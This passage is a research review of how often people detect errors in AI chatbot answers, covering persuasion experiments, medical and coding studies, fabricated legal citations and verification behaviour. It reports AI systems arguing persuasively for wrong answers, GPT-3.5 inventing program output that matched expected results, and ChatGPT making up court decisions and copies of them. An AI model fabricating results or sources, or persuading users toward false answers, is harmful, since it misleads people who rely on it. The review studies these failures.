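Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested feedback without paying participants for accuracy. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first experiment, the adviser was GPT-4.5, instructed to argue as persuasively as it could for an assigned answer. In the first four discussions, the adviser was either always right, always wrong or right half the time. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

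Participants who weren't told the correct answers couldn't tell whether their assistant was reliable. An assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and one that was always right persuaded them 38% of the time. Participants who learned the correct answer after each discussion came to follow a reliable assistant 67% of the time and an unreliable one 21% of the time.

Knowing that an assistant is unreliable doesn't tell people whether its latest answer is wrong. In the first experiment, participants watched the bad assistant make four mistakes in a row before answering a fifth question, which the researchers had picked so that each participant would be unsure of the answer. On that question, 61% still sided with the assistant. Participants accepted 82% of false claims and 76% of true ones on these final questions, a difference that could easily be chance.

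Ordinary users rarely get feedback this quick or clear. Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly ask about things they don't know. The results of financial or dietary advice may take months to appear, a job application can fail for many reasons, and some historical or personal questions never get a definite answer.

### What makes a wrong answer convincing

Researchers have several explanations for why people accept wrong answers so readily. Shaw and Nave argue that people treat fluent, confident text as authoritative, so they feel less of the uncertainty that would normally make them stop and think. They call it "cognitive surrender" when a user adopts the machine's answer without reasoning about it. Marcoccia and colleagues likewise suggest that a fluent answer lowers the point at which people feel they know enough to reply. They add that people may simply trust AI, or that having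 an answer to hand may make committing to it feel easier.

Neither group's experiments separate these causes. Every wrong answer in Shaw and Nave's study was both fluent and confident, so there was no hesitant or clumsy version to compare it with. The film experiments didn't compare different wordings either. Both groups did isolate the effect of having access to the advice, because they assigned access at random. Shaw and Nave also isolated the effect of the advice being right or wrong.

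To test the effect of one feature of a response, researchers have to vary it while holding the answer constant. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports an older experiment that did this with explanations. Participants judged headlines or trivia after seeing a verdict of true or false, either alone or with a reason. False verdicts with reasons were especially persuasive. Jones and colleagues found that whole conversations were substantially more persuasive than a one-line hint giving the answer. This suggests that something in the language persuades people beyond the answer itself, but a conversation combines arguments, flattery and a confident tone, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

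Timing may also matter, because someone who reads an answer before thinking about the question may never form a view that could conflict with it. Shaw and Nave's study and the film experiments both made advice available before people had to answer, and neither tested the reverse order.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, provide indirect evidence of how often people notice wrong answers. They reanalysed ten datasets in which people judged things like skin lesions, colonoscopy images and fake videos with the help of AI. The AI was right 77% of the time. When its advice contradicted a person's own judgment, people kept to their view in 80% of the cases where the AI was wrong, but also in 66% of the cases where it was right.

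Those rates give a d′ of about 0.43, in the same low range as most of Shaw and Nave's conditions, so neither group was good at telling which advice was wrong. But the threshold is at the other extreme, because these people rejected most of what contradicted them, while Shaw and Nave's participants accepted most of what they read. The comparison is loose, since the tasks differ and Berger's figures cover only disagreements, but it suggests that making people think first could make them more resistant to AI without making them much better at judging it.

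Thinking about a question first may not make people harder to persuade when they are unsure. All participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues recorded an answer before the discussion. On the final questions of the first experiment, where their confidence averaged only 21%, the assistant still persuaded 79% of them.

### When it is reasonable to trust

Shaw and Nave say that deferring to AI is "not inherently irrational". If a source is usually right and nothing about an answer looks suspicious, accepting it is often the best policy.

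Suppose checking an answer takes one minute and always reveals an error, and a user who misses an error loses 20 minutes. If 10% of answers are wrong, a user who accepts one without checking loses two minutes on average, so checking is worthwhile. If only 2% are wrong, the average loss is 24 seconds, which is less than the time a check takes. A sensible user would then stop checking and miss every remaining error. If a missed error would waste a whole working day, checking would be worthwhile even at 2%. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) gives the general rule for people who use automated aids, in which the best threshold depends on the value of each of the four outcomes.

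The same reasoning applies to the film experiments. Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that the model would get wrong to rule out sensible delegation as an explanation for the results. But the participants didn't know how the questions had been chosen and had no indication that the advice was bad. In the third experiment, people without AI or incentives attempted about 68% of the questions and got 41% of those right. Anyone who believed that the AI was right more than 41% of the time had grounds to prefer its answer to their own guess, and high confidence in that answer would have been reasonable too.

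The defence is weaker for the participants in Shaw and Nave's study, who could have worked out the answers. The group with incentives and feedback did so more often. The defence is weaker still for the people who watched an assistant fail four times and believed it on the fifth question.

Even justified trust is a problem for anyone who relies on users to find errors, because a user who sensibly accepts every answer catches none of the wrong ones. As models improve, checking becomes less worthwhile for each user, so users may become less likely to catch the errors that remain.

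### From the laboratory to an ordinary chat

People probably notice a smaller share of errors in everyday use than in these experiments, partly because everyday errors are much rarer. Half of the answers in Shaw and Nave's study were wrong, as were nearly all of those in the film study. Research on older automated aids has found that people scrutinise them less as trust builds. Jones and colleagues also warned their participants that the adviser might be wrong and told them to think critically.

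Other features of the experiments make errors harder to notice than usual. Shaw and Nave used the wrong answers that people find most tempting, and the film questions were about details that few viewers would remember. Someone asking about a subject they know well would have a better chance of spotting a mistake. Newer models do better on the film questions. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in July 2026, all three gave a wrong answer about the car in one Italian comedy but often got the other questions right.

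The stakes were also low. Someone paid 30 pence to take a survey has little reason to think hard about the colour of a cartoon turtle, and may assume that the researchers provided the AI because it would help. Paying ten cents per question changed behaviour only slightly, but nobody has tested whether the risk of a wrong dose or a lost job would change it more. Shaw and Nave also told their online participants not to use outside help, so their figures show what people can detect just by thinking. In everyday use people can look things up, though that takes effort.

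These studies recorded participants' final answers and did not count objections, so a rejected answer is only a stand-in for a noticed error. Some participants may have doubted the advice but followed it anyway, and others may have kept their own answer without giving the chatbot's much thought.

With those reservations, the rates from Shaw and Nave's first experiment allow a rough estimate of what users could contribute. If 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, users would doubt 20 of the wrong answers and 66 of the 900 right ones. More than three quarters of the answers they doubted would be right, and 8.7% of the answers they accepted would still be wrong, compared with 10% of all answers. At the rates from the group that had incentives and feedback, users would doubt 42 of the wrong answers and 70 of the right ones, and 6.5% of the answers they accepted would still be wrong.

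## Which users catch which errors

As Jones and colleagues pointed out, people mostly ask about things they don't know, so the person who gets a wrong answer often can't judge it well. Someone who asks a chatbot what might be causing a pain has no diagnosis to compare with the reply. The problem is smaller when people ask for work they could have done themselves, such as a letter or a short program, because they know roughly what a good result looks like. In either case, whether a user catches an error depends on what they know and on whether anything else could reveal it.

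### What gives an error away

The table sorts errors by what could expose them. Both pieces of medical advice come from real chats in an experiment reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026).

| What exposes the error | Example | What the user needs |
|---|---|---|
| A conflict with the user's knowledge | An engineering student reads a mechanics answer that breaks a law she has studied | Knowledge of the subject |
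| A contradiction within the chat | A chatbot recommends calling a partial US phone number and also Australia's emergency number | Attention |
| A failed result | A program crashes, or a link leads nowhere | A way to try the answer out |
| A source that the user can look up | A legal brief cites a court decision that doesn't exist | Some suspicion, and access to the source |
| Nothing within reach | A chatbot tells someone with signs of bleeding around the brain to lie down in a dark room | Help from someone who knows better |

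The same error can belong in different rows for different users. A doctor would see at once that the advice about the dark room was dangerous, but the participant who received it had nothing to compare it with. Another participant had described almost the same symptoms and been told, correctly, to seek emergency care. Anyone who saw both replies would have known one was wrong, but each participant saw only their own.

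Omissions and bad inferences tend to fall in the last row because nothing on the screen looks wrong. If a chatbot leaves a serious illness off a list of possible causes, every item on the list may still be plausible.

Errors that a user can look up also vary in how hard they are to check. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports an analysis by the company LawDistrict of 3,609 AI errors in court cases. Of these, 53% were citations of cases that don't exist, 20% were false quotations, and 26% were misdescriptions of real cases. Anyone with access to a legal database can search for a case name and find that it isn't there. The reader has to open the decision and look for the words to expose a false quotation. Misdescriptions are harder still to catch. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* explains that a misdescribed case passes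 an automated citation check, and that a quick skim may confirm that it concerns a related area of law. The reader has to understand the decision to see that it doesn't support the argument, which is difficult without legal training.

### Learners

Students have difficulty correcting a tutor because they are using it to learn what they would need to know to correct it. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) studied how many errors people caught while learning introductory statistics with a chatbot. According to Stevens News, the news service of Stevens Institute of Technology, the researchers programmed the chatbot to make some errors and placed it in a learning environment like those of online course platforms such as Coursera.

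Participants had reading materials and internet access, so they could in principle have looked up many of the errors, but most still struggled to detect them. The errors they missed also harmed their learning and their belief in their own ability. The evidence for that harm is weaker than a randomised trial would give, because the study was quasi-experimental and lacked full random assignment.

Learners evidently need a reason to click, even when the right answer is only a click away. A follow-up by Li, Song and colleagues (2026), *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, gives three reasons from earlier research why learners miss errors: they trust the chatbot too much, they are overloaded, and they put short-term gains first. Overload seems especially likely for beginners, because someone working hard to follow an explanation of a new concept has little attention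 left for asking whether the explanation is true.

Students who already know the subject are much better at catching errors. In *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) showed 38 engineering students four GPT-5.1 answers to questions on mechanics and electromagnetism. All had taken, or were taking, a course in at least one of the two subjects. Two of the answers were wrong, and the students had to mark each answer correct or incorrect without using AI.

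The engineering students rejected 92.1% of the wrong answers and 21.1% of the right ones. Their sensitivity (d′) was about 2.2, compared with 1.22 for the best group on Shaw and Nave's reasoning problems. Deutsch and Oca conclude that engineering students "do not reliably detect" such errors, which seems harsh given these figures. The students' main weakness was rejecting right answers. On one electromagnetism question, 12 of the 38 rejected a correct solution.

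That weakness would matter more in ordinary use, where most answers are right. If 100 of 1,000 answers were wrong, students with these rates would reject 92 of the wrong answers and about 190 of the right ones, so two thirds of their rejections would be mistaken. But only 1.1% of the answers they accepted would be wrong.

The engineering students knew more than Li's learners and had also been told to look for errors, and the studies can't separate the effects of these two differences. The instructions alone probably don't explain the gap, since a warning alone wasn't enough for Jones and colleagues' participants to tell a good adviser from a bad one. But the test had only four questions, and the two wrong answers concerned basic concepts. A student who has passed a mechanics course may do much worse at catching an error in a long derivation.

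### Patients

Bean and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone falling ill at home, with conditions ranging from a common cold to a blood clot in the lung. Participants played the patient, chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. One group could use whatever they normally would at home, and everyone else was given one of three chatbots.

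When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. Participants using the same models named one less than 34.5% of the time. The table shows where the right answer was lost.

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named by the model working alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
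| Mentioned in the chat with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Listed by the participant at the end | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

Part of the loss occurred because participants left out symptoms. The researchers read 30 of the chats closely and found that 16 began with only partial information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. A patient may not know which symptoms matter, but a doctor would ask about them. An answer based on incomplete information can be reasonable given that information, so the patient has little chance of spotting the error.

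The rest of the loss came after a model had suggested a relevant condition. At most about half of the participants who saw a relevant condition included one in their final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per chat, and 34.0% of these suggestions were correct. Of the conditions participants listed in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, so their own judgment added less than five percentage points over picking from the models' suggestions at random.

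Some participants did better. One appears to have deliberately held back a symptom and used it later to test the model's suggestions, and others steered the conversation away from a mistake. But one participant, when asked to justify their choices, said that "the AI seemed pretty confident", which doesn't show whether it was right.

The group without a chatbot mostly used search engines or went straight to health websites, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as those of the chatbot users. A web page that lists the signs of an illness may help people compare their own case with the description, though the trial didn't test this. Most participants chose the wrong course of action, and the rate was about the same in every group.

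The trial ran from August to October 2024, and all three models are now far behind the best. A newer model could reduce the first kind of loss by asking about missing symptoms. But a better model might not help people choose among its suggestions unless it made fewer wrong ones. The participants were also not ill. Real patients can feel whether a symptom fits, but they may be frightened or in pain.

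### People who ask for code

Users miss errors even in code, which should be the easiest kind of answer to check because they can run it. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2024), Kabir and colleagues found that people missed errors in ChatGPT's answers to programming questions in nearly 40% of cases, according to Deutsch and Oca's summary. More than half of ChatGPT's answers were wrong, but participants often preferred them to correct human answers because they were clear and sounded professional. ChatGPT's code has improved much since then, so its error rate in the study is only of historical interest.

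Even when people who can't program know that code is wrong, they may be unable to explain what is wrong with it. In *INTELLIEXPLAIN*, Yan, LaToza and Yao (2024) had ten students with little or no programming experience work with GPT-3.5 on ten tasks in Python and ten in SQL, a language for querying databases. The researchers chose tasks on which the model's first attempt was wrong, and allowed five minutes for each.

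| | SQL | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Chats in which the student proposed a correction | 51.5% | 65.6% |
| Proposed corrections that were accurate | 38.5% | 42.2% |
| Accurate instructions that led to working code | 60.0% | 94.4% |
| Tasks completed successfully | 10.3% | 26.4% |

These figures cover the three steps of user correction in a single experiment, except that here the student also had to work out the fix. Multiplying the first three rows gives 11.9% for SQL and 26.2% for Python, close to the students' actual success rates. The match is partly luck, because Yan and colleagues counted some of the rates per chat and others per message. Still, the rates suggest that most of the Python errors survived at the step where students wrote corrections. Fewer than half of those corrections were accurate, but the model nearly always produced working code when it received an accurate one.

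The students in this experiment had test cases with the expected outputs, but they couldn't run the code because the program they used to chat with the model didn't execute anything. Many asked the model to simulate running it instead. GPT-3.5 sometimes invented a result that matched the expected output, which hid errors that a real run would have revealed at once. The students who believed the invented result failed the task.

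The same workaround helped when the model wrote out more intermediate steps. Students completed 46.3% of the medium Python tasks but only 28.9% of the easy ones. The medium programs had more of these steps, and students could find a mistake by reading through them even when the final result was made up.

Users can catch some errors without knowing how to code. One task was to count the countries where Spanish is the predominant language, but the model's query counted those where it is an official language. A student objected that "official languages are not necessarily predominant". The objection was about the meaning of the question, which the student could judge as well as any programmer. Yet no student ended up with a working query for any SQL task of medium difficulty or above, so a user can be right about one error and still fail because of the others.

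### Lawyers, who can look it up

Invented court decisions are a good test of whether people who can check an answer do so. Lawyers have a professional duty to know what they are citing, and they can usually find out whether a case exists by searching a legal database.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known example, two New York lawyers filed a brief in 2023 citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's online database of such incidents, reports that they used ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them only limited access to federal cases. When the other side and the court questioned the citations, the lawyers stood by them and submitted what they said were copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. Like the students who asked GPT-3.5 to act out its own code, the lawyers had used the model that made the error to check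 it.

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Damien Charlotin, a French researcher and law lecturer, had recorded 2,334 cases worldwide by 23 November 2026. He includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, with a few exceptions where the use of AI was unconfirmed.

Many of the people responsible for AI-invented citations weren't lawyers. *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026) breaks down the 668 US cases that Charlotin had recorded for 2026 by late July. People representing themselves accounted for 405, lawyers for 256, judges for four and expert witnesses for two. In Canada the share of people without a lawyer was higher, at 83% of the decisions that the legal publisher Lexum reviewed, according to Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée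 par l'IA* (2026). People without a lawyer can search for a case name as well as anyone, but they may not know where to look, or that a chatbot can invent a case.

Lawyers have no such excuse after *Mata*, which the legal press covered widely. Yet Langham's figures for 2025 and the first seven months of 2026 include 464 US cases in which a lawyer was responsible. Even judges, who are supposed to catch others' errors, have issued rulings with invented citations. In October 2026 a US appeals court took a case away from a Mississippi judge over an order that cited a nonexistent decision and quoted people who didn't exist. A law clerk had used an AI tool, according to the law firm Dechert's newsletter *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026). An Oklahoma judge admitted to an investigator that he had used ChatGPT for research on an order that cited two invented cases.

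These numbers don't show how often lawyers fail to check, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI or how many errors they remove before filing. Charlotin thinks there aren't "that many cases, all things considered". His count also leaves out errors that no one noticed. Court filings get far more scrutiny than most documents, because the opposing side has a strong reason to look for mistakes. A false citation in a client memo would probably never reach the database.

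The number of new cases seems to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. He attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools, but some of it may disappear as he finds more decisions. Subtracting these 1,390 cases from the database's total leaves 944, all from before 2026 if the quarters go by the date of the decision. The database held only 712 cases when Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) appeared on 29 December 2025, so Charlotin would have added about 230 older cases since then.

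A fall in invented cases could also leave errors that are harder to catch. In February 2026, a US appeals court observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). Fewer lawyers will find those by searching for a case name.

Scholars also miss errors, even though they can look up a reference in their own field more easily than almost anyone else. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and estimated that papers from 2025 alone contained 146,932 references to works that don't exist. These invented references were especially common in papers by small teams and early-career researchers, who may have had fewer colleagues to read the draft. The people who screen papers for online archives and journals caught only a fraction of them.

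### Whether expertise solves the problem

Experts can recognise errors that others would miss, such as the advice to lie down in a dark room. The engineering students' results suggest that even a course or two helps a great deal. But the cases of the lawyers and scholars show that this ability helps only if the expert reads the answer critically, and experts often use AI to avoid that kind of reading.

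Experts also reject right answers. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which a language model improved doctors' diagnoses only marginally. In both studies, the AI alone did better than the doctors who used it. If the radiologists saw the same findings on which the AI was scored, they must have changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. The doctors in the other study may have done worse than the model because they described the case to it incompletely, as Bean's participants did.

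A larger limitation is that experts need to ask less often than other people. Lawyers know the law, but the two in *Mata* wanted federal decisions they couldn't easily access. A doctor who asks about a tax form is no better placed to catch an error than anyone else. Even among the engineering students, those who used AI more often tended to be worse at judging its answers (correlation −0.36). This may be because relying on AI weakens judgment, or because students who understand the subject less well use it more. With 38 students and four questions, it could also be chance.

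The share of errors that users catch depends on how many of them know the subject. For a rough calculation, suppose that people who know a field catch 92% of errors, as the engineering students did, and everyone else catches 20%, as the participants in Shaw and Nave's first experiment did. If one user in ten knows the field, users as a whole catch 27% of errors. For users to catch half, about 42% of them would have to know the field, and those users would all have to read each answer as carefully as students who had been told that it might be wrong.

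## How much checking users can do, and what makes it easier

People use chatbots largely to save time, and checking the answers uses up some of the time saved. Nobody can check everything, so users have to decide which claims are worth checking.

### When a check is worth the time

A check pays off only if the claim is wrong, the check exposes the error, and the error would have cost the user something. A user should therefore check a claim when

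P(wrong) × P(the check reveals it) × loss > cost of checking

with the loss and the cost in the same unit, such as minutes or dollars.

Suppose an answer makes 20 independent claims, each of which is 2% likely to be wrong and takes two minutes to check. The chance of at least one error is 33% (1 − 0.98^20). A full check takes 40 minutes and the answer contains 0.4 errors on average (20 × 0.02), so a user who checks many such answers spends an average of 100 minutes per error found, even if the checks catch every error. Checking is then worthwhile only if missing an error would be worse than losing 100 minutes. A wrong drug dose easily could be, but a wrong film release date seldom would. If the checks catch only half of the errors, the average time per error found doubles to 200 minutes.

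The price also rises as the model gets better.

| Chance that each claim is wrong | Chance of at least one error in 20 claims | Checking time per error found |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 20 minutes |
| 2% | 33% | 100 minutes |
| 0.5% | 10% | 400 minutes |

Claims in a real answer are seldom independent. One false assumption can make five claims wrong, so errors cluster, and for a given error rate fewer answers contain any. Clustering doesn't change the average time it takes to find each error for someone who checks everything, but a user who has found one error has good reason to check the rest of that answer closely.

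Joko and colleagues (2025) estimate that 88% of the utterances in information-seeking chats contain a claim worth checking. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) cite this estimate in *The Decision to Verify* and conclude that users can't realistically verify every response.

The rule leaves out the harm a check can do. If two of 100 claims are wrong, a check that exposes 90% of errors but also makes the user reject 2% of right claims will, on average, catch 1.8 errors and lose about two right claims. If ten are wrong, the same check will catch nine errors and lose 1.8 right claims. The better the model, the more accurate a check must be to do more good than harm. Rejecting a right claim may do less harm than believing a wrong one, for instance when it only means asking a pharmacist.

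Checking can also make people more likely to believe an error. Yazan and colleagues summarise five experiments by Aslett and colleagues (2024) in which searching online made people 18–22% more likely to rate a false or misleading news article as true.

### Why rarer errors get less scrutiny

By this rule, users are sensible to check less as a model improves, but their attention may drop further than the rule justifies. "Ironies of Automation" (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes this problem in industrial plants and other automated systems. Designers automate a job because they think people are unreliable, then leave people to watch for the machine's rare failures. After about half an hour, even a motivated observer can't keep paying attention to a display on which almost nothing happens. Operators who no longer do the work themselves also lose the skill they need to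 spot a fault.

Researchers call the resulting lack of attention *automation complacency*. In an experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), volunteers carried out flight-simulator tasks while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. Volunteers whose system had constant reliability caught far fewer of its failures than those whose system varied in reliability. The problem disappeared when volunteers only had to watch the gauges. Chatbot users are more like the volunteers who had several tasks, because they usually want the answer for some other piece of work.

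Rare errors are also harder to see, even when people are looking for them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to search cluttered pictures for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Later experiments traced most of this *low-prevalence effect* to the threshold for reporting a target. People who seldom find anything become quicker to decide that nothing is there.

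The same change would make someone reading a chatbot's answers miss a larger share of the errors. A reader with a d′ of 1 and a threshold midway between the curves catches 69% of errors. If the threshold rises by one unit, the reader catches only 31%, with no loss of ability. If the model's error rate fell from 10% to 2% at the same time, the share of answers with an error that the reader misses would fall from 3.1% to 1.4%. Missed errors would therefore fall by only about 55%, even though the model makes 80% fewer errors. Nobody has measured how far chatbot users' thresholds move, and reading text may differ from searching pictures.

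The errors that remain may also be the hardest to check. Yazan and colleagues planned to take factual questions that chatbots answer wrongly from a public collection of bad answers. Current models answered most of those questions correctly, so the researchers wrote five of their six questions themselves, choosing facts on which the web is confusing. One question asked which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. Recent statistics favour Colombia, but a Wikipedia list puts Venezuela higher. A user who doubts "Venezuela" and looks it up may well find it confirmed. Errors of this kind are rare, and a check is unlikely to reveal them.

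### What people say they check

Surveys give some idea of how much people check, but they record what people remember or like to believe about themselves. Lee and colleagues, in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), asked 319 knowledge workers about 936 times they had used AI at work. Workers with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own ability reported more. Many said their effort had shifted from finding information to verifying it. The survey can't show whether confidence in the AI made people check less, or whether the checks they reported would have caught an error.

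The large public polls address checking indirectly. According to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), 49% of US adults used chatbots in February. Of those users, 86% searched for information with them and 42% sought medical advice. More than a third (37%) felt very or extremely confident in their ability to use chatbots. Asked how using chatbots affected how informed they were, 58% of users said it helped and 10% said it hurt. The published questions did not cover whether users check what they read. In August, Pew Research Center's *From diagnoses to treatments* (2026) reported that nearly all Americans who use chatbots for health find the information helpful, but people who had believed a wrong answer would also call it helpful.

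KFF (2026), a US health research organisation, polled 2,480 adults in May. Most people who use social media and AI said they could tell true information from false, and KFF suggested that this confidence may be why few check it. The detailed figures cover only people who get health information from social media, of whom 36% follow up with a doctor at least most of the time and 35% consult another online source that often.

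Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media* cites an earlier KFF poll in which about 42% of those who had used AI for advice on physical health never followed up with a health professional. So at most about 58% could have had the advice checked by one. The true number is probably lower, since someone can see a doctor without mentioning the chatbot. Some of the advice was no doubt too trivial to need a doctor.

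Checking with a doctor is also expensive. In the same KFF poll, about one in five people who used AI for health advice said difficulty affording care was a major reason. Among those with incomes below $40,000, the share was 32%. These users turned to a chatbot partly because they had trouble affording care, which also makes it hard for them to check its answers with a doctor.

### What people do when they can check

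Yazan and colleagues observed people as they checked a chatbot's answers. They recruited 199 people online to answer six multiple-choice questions. For each question, a chatbot built on GPT-4.1 displayed its answer with links, and three of its six answers were wrong. Participants could question the chatbot, press a button that opened a Google search, or use any other source. A browser extension logged the pages they visited.

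Most participants either always checked or never did. Eighty-two opened at least one page that wasn't an AI tool, such as a website or a list of search results, on all six questions. Another 63 never opened such a page, and the remaining 54 did so on some questions but not others.

When asked afterwards how they had decided what to trust, 115 participants gave answers that the researchers classed as conditional checking, meaning that they looked things up only in certain cases. But at least 61 of them had opened ordinary web pages either for all six questions or for none. They may still have opened more pages for some questions than for others, or consulted a second AI only occasionally. Even so, this mismatch is a reason for caution about surveys in which people report that they check "when it matters".

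There was no measurable difference in how often people looked up the chatbot's right and wrong answers, as would happen if they had no idea which were which. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open an outside page. People were somewhat more likely to open one if they thought the question was hard for a chatbot.

Opening more web pages was not associated with better results either. The researchers suggest that participants anchored on the chatbot's answer and stopped as soon as one page agreed with it. The confusing questions probably contributed too, because searching for them turned up the same wrong answers that had caused the chatbot's errors.

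The evidence for checking a chatbot's answer with a second AI is weaker than Yazan and colleagues suggest when they recommend it as an alternative to web search. People who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate, but a given person was no more accurate on questions where they used those tools more than usual, so the difference may reflect the kind of person who uses them. Visits to other AI tools were also associated with significantly better results only when the first chatbot had been right, which is less useful to a user who hopes to catch an error.

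The participants weren't typical users either. Most people who started the study left when they learned they had to install the extension, and those who stayed knew they were being watched. A smaller proportion of typical users likely check everything.

### The notice under the answer

Chatbots commonly display a notice that they can make mistakes and that users should check important information. The argument for such notices is that people can't weigh a risk they don't know about. Someone who has never heard that a chatbot can invent a court decision assumes there is no chance of error, so no check seems worthwhile. A notice takes almost no effort to add and reaches newcomers while they are using the product. Users also have to take some of the responsibility, because only they know what is at stake, such as whether a question about a dose is for a crossword or a sick child.

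The argument against telling users to check the model's answers is that such a notice moves the work of finding errors onto the people least able to do it. The developer can measure how often the model is wrong and can correct a common error once for everybody. If 1,000 users receive the same false claim and each spends two minutes checking it, they spend about 33 hours in total. On this view, the notice lets the company treat a fault in the product as carelessness by the user, and gives it a defense when someone is harmed. The arrangement would be fairer if the notice made checking easier, but checking takes as much effort as before.

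A notice that appears in the same words under every answer can't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. At most, it can make them doubt every answer a little more.

A notice urging users to verify an answer may not get them to do it. In *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search* (2026), Knor, Reiss and colleagues tested such notices on 1,417 people in Germany. Participants saw AI search answers about the 2024 European elections and chose whether to verify them. The study was a conjoint experiment, which varies several features at random so that researchers can estimate the effect of each. The answers differed in topic, in whether the content was true, in whether a disclaimer urged the reader to verify, and in what sources they cited.

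Neither disclaimers nor cited sources made people significantly more likely to verify the content. Its topic and whether it was true did affect their choice, and people verified more often when they were already sceptical. Knor and colleagues conclude that existing doubt drives verification more than habit does, and warn that cues meant to encourage checking could reduce it.

Participants in that study only said what they would verify and didn't have to spend the time, so people may check less in practice. Many had presumably seen such notices before, and an experiment that adds one more can't measure what people have learned from years of seeing them. A public that had never been warned might check even less. A notice would be more useful if it stated how often the model gets that type of question wrong, since users know less about this than about any other term in the rule.

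### Friendly and conversational answers

An aid to checking helps people tell right answers from wrong ones only if it raises their d′. Many experiments can't show whether it does, because they don't include both right and wrong answers.

A chatbot's tone can affect how credible its errors seem. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar had 477 people try what they believed was a new health assistant. Each participant picked a question from a list and got a false answer, such as that ginger can work better than chemotherapy against cancer, in a more or a less conversational style. People found the information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. The researchers attribute this to a weaker "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines are mechanical and lack human judgment. Because every answer was false, the experiment can't show whether a conversational style would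 also have made true answers more credible.

The experiment by Yazan and colleagues also varied tone. About half of the participants used a neutral chatbot, and the rest used a warm one that gave the same answers with emojis, emotional words and an opening "Amazing question!". The table converts the results into odds, the chance of accepting an answer divided by the chance of rejecting it. If half of people accept an answer, doubling the odds raises that share to two thirds. The last three rows compare people one standard deviation apart, which is a typical difference between two people.

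| | Odds of accepting a wrong answer | Odds of accepting a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Warm chatbot instead of neutral | × 2.1 | × 1.9 |
| More trust in chatbots | × 2.0 | × 1.7 |
| Feeling more familiar with the topic | × 1.5 | × 1.4 |
| Thinking the question harder for the chatbot | × 0.15 | × 0.21 |

Warmth raised users' agreement with the chatbot by nearly the same amount whether its answers were right or wrong. Yazan and colleagues stress that the increase was statistically significant only for wrong answers (p = 0.030), but the increase for right answers narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). The simpler reading is that warmth makes people more willing to accept any answer, which would also explain why it had no clear effect on overall accuracy in a test where half of the answers were wrong. A colder chatbot would therefore make users reject more right answers as well as more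 errors.

The other rows have the same pattern. People who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot rejected its answer far more often, whether the answer was right or wrong. Some of the causation may run the other way, because participants rated difficulty after answering, and someone who had just rejected an answer might well decide that the question was hard.

Knowing something about AI came closest to a real improvement. Participants who were more familiar with terms such as "token" and "hallucination" found the right answer more often when the chatbot was wrong, and did not do significantly worse when it was right. They weren't significantly less likely to accept the chatbot's wrong answer, so their advantage seems to have come from choosing better once they had rejected it.

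### Links to sources

A link can shorten a check from several minutes to one click and a short read, but it can also make the check seem unnecessary. According to *Just Checking*, a 2025 essay, people in a study by Li and Aral (2025) trusted AI-generated content more when it came with citations and links, even when the citations were wrong or made up.

Knor and colleagues similarly found that people were less likely to verify an answer when its sources were highly credible. That can be reasonable, since an answer is more likely to be right if it cites an election authority whose page supports it. But without checking, the reader knows only that the answer names the authority, and a model can attach a respected name to a false claim as easily as to a true one.

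Few people seem to open the links in a chatbot's answers. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, every answer came with working links, but these made up only about 1% of the ordinary web pages participants visited. People who wanted to check preferred to run their own search. A separate search is more independent, because a page the chatbot picked may be the source of its error. But it is also slower, and *Just Checking* points out that search results and chatbots increasingly draw on the same AI-written material.

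So far, links have raised trust in both right and wrong answers, and neither study shows that they help people tell them apart. Links might help if readers followed them, since a page that contradicts the answer is strong evidence against it.

### Buttons that run a check

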